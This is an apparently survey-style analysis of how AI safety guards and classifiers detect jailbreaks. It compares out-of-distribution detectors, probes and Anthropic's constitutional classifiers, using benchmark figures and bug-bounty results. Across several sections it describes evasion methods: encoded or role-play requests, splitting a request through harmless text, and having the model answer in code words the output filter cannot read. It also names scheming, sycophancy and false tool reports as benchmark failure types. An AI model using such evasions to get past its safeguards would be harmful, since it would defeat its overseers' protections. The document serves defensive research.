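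### Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the text consists of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$, and the model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, then

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\Big).$$

A text in which every token has a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Because the formula averages over the whole text, a short strange passage may barely raise the perplexity of a long ordinary one. Suppose a model gives 95 of a message's 100 tokens a probability of 1/10 and the other five a probability of 1/10,000. The five strange tokens raise the perplexity only from 10 to 14. Windowed perplexity reduces this problem by scoring short stretches separately. A ten-token stretch containing all five strange tokens has a perplexity of about 316.

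Mahalanobis distance uses a model's internal representation of a text, which is a vector of several thousand numbers. Engineers collect the vectors of many harmless training messages and compute their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the numbers vary and which of them vary together. The squared distance of a new vector $z$ is

$$D^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

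For example, suppose the vectors have two numbers, with a mean of 0, variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation, so that $D^2 = z_1^2/4 + z_2^2/0.25$. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean, but their values of $D^2$ are 1 and 16, because harmless messages often differ from the mean by 2 in the first direction and almost never in the second. If the vectors follow a normal distribution, 61% of harmless messages have a larger $D^2$ than (2, 0), and only 0.03% have a larger $D^2$ than (0, 2). A threshold of 9.2 on $D^2$ would flag 1% of harmless messages like those used to compute $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, along with anything at (0, 2).

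### A benchmark with known gaps in the training data

Feng and colleagues trained their own guards to ensure that the failures in their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), were new to them. This also keeps the benchmark from going out of date when developers train newer guards on those failures.

The guard's training set has 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a collection used to build many open guards, and a language model wrote answers at different levels of harm. Another model then scored the harm in each conversation, and the score was used to label it safe or unsafe. In an audit, a judge model searched the training data for the defining features of each test set. It reported jailbreaks in 2.9% of a sample of the guard's training conversations, but Feng and colleagues attribute most such matches to the judge's mistakes.

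The benchmark has seven kinds of failure that the training set leaves out:

- Jailbreaks, which include encoded requests, harmful questions surrounded by irrelevant text, and make-believe settings.
- False claims about tools, as when a software call fails and the assistant reports success.
- Hidden tool use, such as emailing a user's data to someone else without telling the user.
- Computer code with security flaws.
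- Scheming, where the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to hide it.
- Extreme flattery, or sycophancy.
- Advice meant to give the assistant control over the user.

Only the first involves an attacker. The others are failures of the target model, so an average over all seven is a poor guide to jailbreaks.

The combined score of a conversation $x$ is

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x),$$

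where $S_{\text{OOD}}$ is the perplexity, the Mahalanobis distance or the average of both after rescaling. Feng and colleagues chose the largest weight $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. They then reset the threshold so that the combined score, like the guard's own, flagged 1% of the familiar safe conversations. The extra detectors therefore add no false alarms on traffic that resembles the training data.

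These are the recall figures for guards built from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters:

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
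| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The average includes the familiar conversations. For the seven unfamiliar sets alone, it rises from 31.3% to 39.2%.

The guard caught about half as many jailbreaks as familiar unsafe conversations, and the two detectors together closed about half of that gap. Nobody had designed these jailbreaks to evade this guard, so the results support the view that unfamiliarity contributes to missed attacks. Some of the jailbreaks may also be harder to judge than the familiar conversations, which could explain part of the gap.

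The detectors were almost useless for deceptive tool use and insecure code, although the training data had nothing like them. In the tool conversations, only a few tokens are surprising, so they have little effect on average perplexity. The low Mahalanobis scores are harder to explain, but Feng and colleagues suggest that a guard's internal representation can drop distinctions that didn't matter in training. A guard that has learnt only to separate safe from unsafe conversations may represent flawed code much like an ordinary safe answer. Because the detector measures distance in this representation, a new kind of conversation can still be close to the training data.

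The size of the improvement also depends on the detector's setup and the false positive limit. The Mahalanobis detector in the table uses the trained guard's activations at the last token. Five other combinations of model and token gave averages between 39.3% and 40.6%, barely better than the guard alone. The researchers compared these combinations on the test sets, so the chosen version may look somewhat better than it would on new failures. When they allowed only 0.5% false positives, adding both detectors raised the average only from 33.7% to 35.5%.

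### Larger guards and more varied training data

A developer could use a larger guard instead of adding a detector. Among guards built from the Qwen2.5 models, average recall rose from 29.3% with 1.5 billion parameters to 36.0% with 32 billion. Adding both detectors to the smallest guard raised its recall to 36.7%, slightly above that of the largest guard without them, which is about 20 times its size. On jailbreaks alone, recall was 12.4% for the small guard, 32.0% for the large one, and 35.9% for the small one with both detectors.

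The Gemma guards did not improve as steadily with size. With both detectors, average recall was 34.8% for the 2-billion-parameter model, 45.7% for 9 billion and 40.8% for 27 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit the largest model. The detectors raised jailbreak recall by 16 to 26 points in five of the six models tested, but by only 2 points in the largest Gemma.

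Training several guards did not by itself improve recall. When Feng and colleagues trained five copies and used the highest score from any of them, average recall fell slightly, to 37.1%. The copies nearly always agreed, so they were wrong about the same conversations.

More varied training data might also help a guard catch new attacks. To test this, the researchers added some of the failure sets to the training data and measured recall on the others. Some sets resemble each other, so a gain in recall could come from that similarity alone. For instance, training on one kind of tool deception helps a guard recognise the other. The researchers therefore compared two arrangements for each held-out failure. In the "union", they trained six guards, each on one of the other failures, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. In "all-but-one", they trained a single guard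 on all six. Both arrangements can benefit from similar sets, but only the second can learn something more general from the combination.

| Held-out failure (Gemma 2 9B) | Original guard | Union of six guards | One guard trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
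| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

The single guard did much better on scheming and hidden tool use, about the same on most other failures, and worse on jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues conclude that varied data help with some new failures, but that developers should not rely on this.

However, the comparison favours the union. Each of its six guards flags 1% of familiar safe conversations, so if they flag different ones, the union flags up to 6%, compared with 1% for the single guard. A fairer test would raise the six thresholds until the union also flagged 1%, which would lower its recall.

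The original guard is a better baseline for jailbreaks because it has the same false positive rate as the single guard. Adding training sets for the six other failures, none of which consisted of jailbreaks, raised jailbreak recall by 11 to 31 points in five of the six models and left it unchanged in the sixth. This fits the generalisation view, though the extra data also gave the guards more unsafe examples overall.

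### Harmless messages in an unfamiliar language

With the thresholds unchanged, the Gemma 9B guard alone flagged none of MOOD's 500 harmless Swahili conversations. It flagged 10.9% when perplexity was added, 98.4% when Mahalanobis distance was added, and 97.8% with both. The version that caught the most jailbreaks would therefore have been unusable for Swahili speakers.

Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector. The share of Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on the failures stayed at 44.8%. Correcting this kind of mistake takes few examples once someone has noticed it. But 7.6% is still far above the intended 1%, and an operator would have to find and check examples for every language, profession and file format that the original data lacked.

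The correction may also let harmful messages through. Once Swahili counts as familiar, the guard has to judge Swahili messages mostly on its own. Its perfect score on the harmless ones could mean that it passes everything in Swahili. WildGuard's poor results in Bengali make this a real possibility, but MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations to test it.

Detectors for models that read both images and text have a similar problem. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) examined JailDAM, a detector trained only on harmless inputs. In JailDAM's original test, 95% of the inputs it flagged were attacks. When the test also included harmless inputs from new fields, such as questions about medical images, this share fell to 57%. The detector still caught about the same share of attacks, but it often mistook unfamiliar harmless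 inputs for attacks.

The paper's remedy is to compare each input with known harmful examples as well as harmless ones. In one version, the score is

$$s(z) = D_{\text{harmless}}(z) - D_{\text{harmful}}(z),$$

the distance to the nearest cluster of harmless examples minus the distance to the nearest cluster of harmful ones. Suppose harmful messages in the two-dimensional example have their mean at (0, 3) and the same variances as harmless ones. The points (0, 2) and (0, −2) are both at distance 4 from the harmless mean, so a detector that measures only unfamiliarity treats them alike. Their distances from the harmful mean are 2 and 10, which gives scores of 2 and −6. The detector can flag the first point and pass the second.

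Comparing the two distances worked better than measuring unfamiliarity alone. On LLaVA, an open model that reads images, another version of the method caught 94% of attacks and flagged 10% of harmless inputs, while JailDAM caught 71% and flagged 27%. But this approach needs harmful examples, so it could again miss attacks that resemble none of them.

### Detectors that track framing or changes between layers

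FrameShield, a detector described in *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026), uses the target model's activations to check whether a request is presented in an unusual way. A user of the cooking service, for example, might ask for a bread recipe (the goal) as part of a film scene about a baker (the framing). A small network learns to split the activations into a goal vector and a framing vector by training on pairs of prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, or share a framing but differ in goal. FrameShield then measures how far a new prompt's framing vector departs from the main patterns in about 1,200 harmless prompts.

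Farzam and colleagues tested FrameShield on fluent prompts that keep a harmful goal and change only its presentation, which should be the hardest kind to catch using perplexity. Across eight open models, the best-layer version labelled between 74% and 94% of prompts correctly, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield, an earlier activation-based detector. Accuracy combines missed attacks with false alarms, so these figures do not show how FrameShield would perform at a 1% false positive rate.

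The split between goal and framing is also incomplete. In Llama 3 8B, the framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing vector, and the goal still explained 18%. Even with a perfect split, a detector that ignored the goal would give the same score to a harmful request and a harmless one in the same film scene. It would be responding to a suspicious format, much as MD-Judge seemed to do with jailbreak templates.

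Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), from Zhang and colleagues, tracks a prompt through every layer of the target model. It uses a reference set of 800 harmless and 800 plainly harmful prompts. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. If the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, the average is 5.5. If the 20 nearest are harmful and the next ten are harmless, it is 25.5. A standard anomaly detector, fitted only to harmless prompts, then flags prompts whose averages follow an unusual pattern across the layers.

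Zhang and colleagues expected a jailbreak to start near the harmful prompts and move towards the harmless ones in later layers, as the disguise takes effect. They trained their detector, MTK, without any jailbreaks and tested it on ten kinds. Its average AUC across the ten was between 0.92 and 0.95 on the four chat models tested. On Llama 2, MTK caught 95% of attacks that used machine-optimised strings, while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words. Both sets of harmless prompts came from collections that also supplied the reference bank, so this result does not show how MTK handles unfamiliar harmless traffic.

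The detectors' results are hard to compare because the tests used different attacks:

| Detector | Attacks in the test | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Guard with perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | Encodings, irrelevant wrapping and make-believe settings | Recall at 1% false positives |
| FrameShield | Fluent prompts that present the same harmful goal in different ways | Accuracy |
| MTK | Optimised strings, evolved templates, internet templates, prompts refined by another LLM, persuasion, split requests, translation into Zulu and others | AUC |

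### What happens at deployment thresholds

A detector with a high AUC (also called AUROC) can still perform poorly at the thresholds a large service would use, because AUC averages recall over every false positive rate, including ones no operator would accept. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) instead measured recall at fixed false positive rates. They used four open chat models and twelve families of published attacks to test MTK, three other detectors based on activations or gradients, and windowed perplexity. None of the attacks were adapted to the detectors.

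The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of everyday instructions. At the same thresholds, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model flagged more than 5% of harmless prompts. The detectors therefore tended to flag harmless prompts from real users more often than harmless curated ones.

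The researchers then set the thresholds on ToxicChat and tested them on other prompts from the same collection. This brought the false positive rates close to their targets but lowered recall. A linear probe on Llama 2, for example, had caught 95% of the attacks with the Dolly threshold but flagged 20% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. With thresholds set on real prompts, it caught 71% of the attacks at a target false positive rate of 5% and 36% at a target of 1%.

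The ranges below are for the four chat models, with each attack family counting equally:

| Detector | Average AUC | Average recall at 5% | Average recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.91–0.96 | 55–74% | 13–37% |
| Linear probe | 0.88–0.95 | 40–71% | 19–42% |
| GradSafe (compares gradients) | 0.79–0.95 | 35–70% | 18–22% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.59–0.93 | 9–53% | 1–27% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.52–0.60 | 12–25% | 9–17% |

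This ranking isn't fair, because Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt HiddenDetect, and they also had to adapt GradSafe for three of the models. But at the stricter setting, no detector averaged more than 42% recall, and MTK caught only 17% of attacks on Llama 3, where it had the highest AUC of all.

One family of attacks, which adds an optimised string to a fixed template, shows how this can happen. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUC of 0.94 for these attacks. It caught 11% of them at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them at one that flagged 7.6%. The attacks' scores lay close together, just below the first threshold, so a small change in harmless traffic could determine whether the detector caught nearly all of them or very few.

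The choice of reference prompts also mattered. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 harmful prompts in MTK's bank with ones shaped like this attack, recall on that attack family rose from 0.2% to 100% on Llama 3, but average recall on the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change did not improve recall on the targeted family, and average recall on the others fell from 47% to 10%. Adding examples of a missed attack can therefore make this type of detector worse overall.

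### A hundred thousand false alarms for 70 catches

Even a detector with a low false positive rate will mostly flag harmless messages if attacks are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of exchanges that are attacks, $r$ the recall and $\alpha$ the false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct (the precision) is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of which are attacks. Its detector has a recall of 70%, the best jailbreak result in MOOD, and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 70 attacks and raises about 100,000 false alarms (1% of the 9,999,900 harmless exchanges), so about one flag in 1,430 is correct. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0007%.

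The result depends on how common attacks are. With 10,000 attacks instead of 100, the detector would catch 7,000, and nearly 7% of its flags would be correct. The result also assumes that harmless traffic resembles the data used to set the threshold. If 2% of the exchanges were in a language as unfamiliar as Swahili was in MOOD, a guard with both detectors would wrongly flag 97.8% of those 200,000 exchanges.

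Blocking every flagged message would interrupt about 1,430 harmless exchanges for each attack stopped. Blocking them all makes sense only if answering one attack is at least 1,430 times as bad as interrupting one harmless exchange. An operator might accept that many interruptions if the service could help someone build a biological weapon, but is unlikely to if the worst it could do is insult someone.

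Human review doesn't interrupt users, but it is expensive, and attackers may already have their answers by the time a reviewer sees the flag. At one minute per flag, reviewing 100,000 flags takes about 1,670 hours, or a day's work for more than 200 people. Review is more useful for discovering new types of attack, finding accounts that attack repeatedly, and identifying groups of harmless messages that the detector should learn to accept. Reviewers can do all of this from a sample of the flags.

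An operator can also send flagged messages to a slower, more accurate classifier before deciding whether to block them. If that classifier caught 90% of the attacks it received and flagged 1% of the harmless messages, the service would stop 63 attacks with about 1,000 false alarms. This calculation is probably optimistic because it assumes the second classifier is as accurate on unusual messages as on ordinary ones, and the messages flagged by the first detector may be unusual enough to confuse it.

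### Why fluent attacks escape

The best way to decide whether a message is harmful would be to compare how likely it is to come from a harmful user and from a harmless one:

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{harmful})}{p(x \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

A detector fitted only to harmless messages estimates only the ratio's denominator, which is how probable a message is among harmless users. Suppose someone sends the cooking service a friendly greeting in Morse code. Such messages are very rare, and about equally so among harmless and harmful users, so the ratio is close to 1. The detector flags the greeting anyway because the denominator is tiny. Then someone asks what to do with ground wheat to get "something to put under my butter". If harmful users send such veiled questions 1,000 times as often as harmless users do, the ratio is 1,000, but the detector still passes the question if its wording is as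 probable as that of other food questions.

Perplexity is especially vulnerable to this. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, windowed perplexity at a 1% false positive rate caught every attack in the optimised-string family on three of the four chat models. On those three models, its average recall for the other eleven families was only about 4% to 10%.

Activation-based detectors can do better, because text that reads smoothly may still produce unusual activations. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives, MTK caught between 73% and 91% of prompts that another LLM had refined. It caught between 48% and 73% of one set of persuasive prompts, though that set had only 44 prompts. Attacks become harder to detect as their wording and activations get closer to those of harmless prompts, and a detector cannot distinguish between identical requests from honest and malicious people.

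Similarly, attacks that build up over several messages are hard to detect because each message looks harmless. The two detectors in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* failed to detect multi-turn attacks when their training data included none. Adding five to ten examples greatly improved detection. This is encouraging for developers who already have examples of an attack, but it also means that the detectors did not flag the attacks as unfamiliar before those examples were added.

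*SafeDream* (2026) describes a detector designed specifically to flag multi-turn attacks before the target model complies. On one benchmark, it flagged them an average of 1.1 turns before compliance, while WildGuard typically flagged them only after the harmful answer. SafeDream also flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations, compared with 22.4% for WildGuard. At SafeDream's rate, a service with 10 million harmless conversations would still get 790,000 false alarms.

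## Can training and updating keep pace with new attacks?

As an alternative to flagging unfamiliar inputs, developers can train a filter on every kind of jailbreak they can generate before release, or retrain it quickly whenever a new one appears. If the generalisation view is right, broad training should also help against attacks the developers didn't foresee, whereas on the security view skilled people should keep getting through, though perhaps more slowly. Much of the best evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published work on two generations of a filter, along with the results of paying people to break it.

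### Building a classifier from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wanted to stop universal jailbreaks that could help a non-expert build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They argue that, because such a project has many steps and a novice can't check whether a model's answers are right, the most dangerous jailbreak reliably gets detailed answers to nearly every question in the domain.

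The method starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules about what to block and what to allow. In the chemical weapons example, the rules forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals but permit explanations of high-school chemistry. A cooking service might forbid bread recipes but permit questions about the history of wheat.

A language model without safety training then writes requests that cover all the rules, with harmful and harmless answers to each. The engineers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. One request for a bread recipe might become a French request, a role-play and a French role-play, all with the same label. They also give a model descriptions of known attacks and have it write new ones, including long prompts and conversations with several turns. They add ordinary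 harmless queries to limit false positives.

The finished system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt and learns to block users' attempts to agree on a code with the target model, because the output classifier reads only the answer and wouldn't have the key to decode it. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

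Let $p_t$ be the estimate after token $t$. During training, Sharma and colleagues compare the answer's label with

$$(1-\omega)\,p_t + \omega \max_{s \le t} p_s,$$

where $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through. At first, the classifier learns from every token, which keeps training stable. Later, only the highest estimate so far counts, which matches how the filter works in use. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.8, the answer stops at the third token, and the later drop to 0.3 makes no difference.

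### Paying people to break it

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively participated. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding a single strategy that would get answers to ten questions about weapons. For each question, the researchers drew up a list of key points from the answers of a model without safeguards. An LLM graded the answers participants obtained against the list, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as much as the unprotected model's. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

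None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions at half the detail of the unprotected model, though nine contained answers to at least seven. At the unprotected model's full detail, no report contained answers to more than five.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that nobody found a universal jailbreak, but this depends on the definition. The follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), describes a universal jailbreak as one that works on most questions in a domain. By that definition, nine reports would qualify if answers needed only half the detail. One point in favour of the original conclusion is that many of the high-scoring answers were long but not very useful.

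One reported attack at first seemed to get every question answered. The cause was a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer, so more training data would not have fixed it.

The prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. For a practical version, Sharma and colleagues used smaller models, added many more permitted topics and reset the thresholds. This version covered only chemical weapons, and they tested it automatically. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 0.38-point increase was therefore not measured on the system that went through thousands of hours of red-teaming.

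The automated test included 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training augmentations. These held-out attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and under 5% of the time with them. Classifiers also generally became more robust as the engineers added more kinds of augmentation. Both results support the generalisation view, as does Feng and colleagues' finding that training on other failures usually raised a guard's jailbreak recall. But the automated test was fixed rather than adaptive. Sharma and colleagues also chose the thresholds partly from results on the jailbreak dataset, which may have somewhat inflated the final score.

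### What attackers found next

Further testing at Anthropic found two weaknesses in this design. Red-teamers scattered the pieces of a request through a longer harmless text and had the target model reassemble them. They also got the model to answer in code words or metaphors that the output classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the prompt, like the greenhouse reply about bread.

These disguises made the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, under two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

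An attacker who gets wrong answers and can't recognise them has gained much less than the success rate suggests. But one of the two attacks reduces the model's ability much less than the other, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find new disguises that preserve more of it.

The solution is an exchange classifier, which replaces both older classifiers. It first judges the prompt alone, then judges the prompt together with the answer so far, after each batch of tokens. It needed no special training, as the same kind of classifier that had read only prompts also worked when given the answer.

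To compare the two designs, Cunningham and colleagues set both to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat. Red-teamers then tried to get a model protected by each design to answer eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of the questions with half the detail an unprotected model would give. The red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. One attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours to find.

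If the exchange classifier really is better, the old design probably did worse partly because its output classifier didn't see the prompt. But that classifier was also smaller, so some of the gain could come from extra computation. The two systems guarded different target models too, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

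The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older design. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. If the two cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per exchange, and the first passes on a share $e$ of traffic, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and sent it about 10% of traffic, so the cascade used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second classifier on everything. Newer models and more efficient software reduced the total further, to 1/5.4 of what the single exchange classifier used.

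A false alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check, so the operator can set a low threshold for flagging. But an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the cascade's recall can't be higher than the first stage's.

Red-teamers in the bounty programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, but none got answers to all eight questions. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is what the security view predicts, and it means a bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is only weak evidence that none exists.

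### Linear probes as the first check

The final version of the system replaces the first classifier with a linear probe on the target model's activations. The target model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all the layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, would need about 8 billion.

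Training such a probe is awkward because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score after every token. Suppose two conversations start with the same questions about wheat, then one moves on to a bread recipe and the other to a harmful request. Ordinary training would pull the probe's estimated probability of harm towards 50% for the shared opening, even though those questions are harmless.

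Cunningham and colleagues address this in two steps. They average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't set off an alarm. They then weight the error at each position $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ is 1 in their main version. A position with a score of 4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score at almost no penalty, while a confident alarm in a harmless conversation is heavily penalised.

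The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two made fairly different mistakes, and together they did better than either alone. However, the probe flagged more harmless science requests.

This is a much better result than in *False Sense of Security*, where probes trained on two small collections had mostly learnt the phrasing of the harmful prompts. Anthropic's probe was trained on a larger and more varied set, which may explain the difference. But its training and test data covered the same domain, so the result doesn't show that the probe would recognise other kinds of harm.

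In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of their scores to decide whether to flag the exchange. Throughout December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", a trial in which the verdicts don't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. At that rate, 10 million exchanges would produce about 5,000 flags, compared with 100,000 from a detector with a false positive rate of 1%.

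Comparing the 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, as Cunningham and colleagues do, exaggerates the improvement, because the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic when they rebuilt it. The clearer gain is in computation, which is about 40 times lower than for the single-exchange classifier.

Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions.

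### How much a few vulnerabilities can show

These counts are small, so the rates calculated from them are uncertain. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and finding two is compatible, at the 95% level, with an expected number from 0.24 to 7.2. For 226,000 queries, that is about 0.001 to 0.032 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, a range that includes the older design's rate of 0.019.

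The table gives the same calculation for all four systems, with computing costs relative to the older design.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% range | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 150% | 0.038% |
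| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

If the first two systems were equally robust and the 15 vulnerabilities were spread at random over their queries, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer about 25% of the time, so its lower rate could easily be luck. Even if its true rate is 0.009, the top of the range would fall below the older design's measured rate only after nearly 800,000 queries.

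Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. If all four systems were equally robust, the newer ones would do at least this well about 4% of the time. So the newer designs are probably better as a group, but the counts can't show which changes helped.

Even these calculations are optimistic, because they treat vulnerabilities as independent when one person who finds a trick may submit several versions of it. The conditions also changed between tests. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with grading criteria. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the counts may make the newer systems look worse than they are.

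Anthropic also built the filters, ran the tests and set the standard for success. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) independently compares later models and reports no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costing less than an estimated $14,000. This is good evidence that strong safeguards make attacks expensive, though a skilled attacker might invent a cheaper method than the public ones FAR.AI used.

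### Retraining after the first attack

A developer who can't foresee every attack may still be able to respond to a new one before many people use it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six families of jailbreak, using Llama Guard 2 as the input filter for three chat models that are now outdated. For each family, the defender received as few as one successful example. Another LLM then wrote up to 1,000 variations that used the same strategy for different harmful requests, and the defender trained the filter on these and on harmless conversations.

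With one example per family, this reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind. The reduction was 93.6% for variants that the guard had not trained on. In one family, for example, the guard trained on requests in a simple letter-shifting cipher or in numerical character codes, and was tested on requests in Morse code.

The variations cut the average attack success rate from about 12%, when the defender only repeated the original examples, to 1.3%, when there were 1,000 variations per family. A simpler defence, in which an LLM wrote text-matching rules to describe the attack, worked well on attacks like the examples but much less well on the variants.

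The guard may have learnt to recognise suspicious formats instead of harmful requests. Peng and colleagues measured false positives on ordinary WildChat conversations, which would rarely include harmless questions in Morse code. A guard could therefore have blocked everything in Morse and still produced few false positives. They also trained the guard on WildChat conversations, which they say may partly explain why its false positives rose so little.

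Retraining only helps if someone notices the attack. Suppose the operator detects each successful use of a jailbreak with probability $d$, attackers use it $\lambda$ times a day, and retraining takes $T$ days. The expected number of successful uses before the fix is

$$\frac{1}{d} + \lambda T.$$

If $d$ is 10%, $\lambda$ is 5 and $T$ is 2 days, attackers succeed about 20 times. That might be acceptable if each success produces an insult, but 20 detailed answers could give someone most of what they need to build a weapon. Peng and colleagues therefore warn against relying on rapid response alone where a single answer could do serious harm.

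### A guard that updates itself

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) combine retraining with OOD detection so that the system finds its own examples of new attacks. They first tested the 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard on 100 unsafe prompts. Disguising the prompts reduced the share it blocked from 72% in plain English to 50% inside a role-play template, 20% inside computer code and 12% in Base64.

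Their own guard is built on GPT-2, a very small language model from 2019. It flags a prompt as unfamiliar if the prompt is far, by Mahalanobis distance, from both the safe and the unsafe training examples. It caught 95.5% of the attacks across ten kinds of jailbreak. Judging by its reported precision, it also flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts, even though these came from the same dataset as its training examples.

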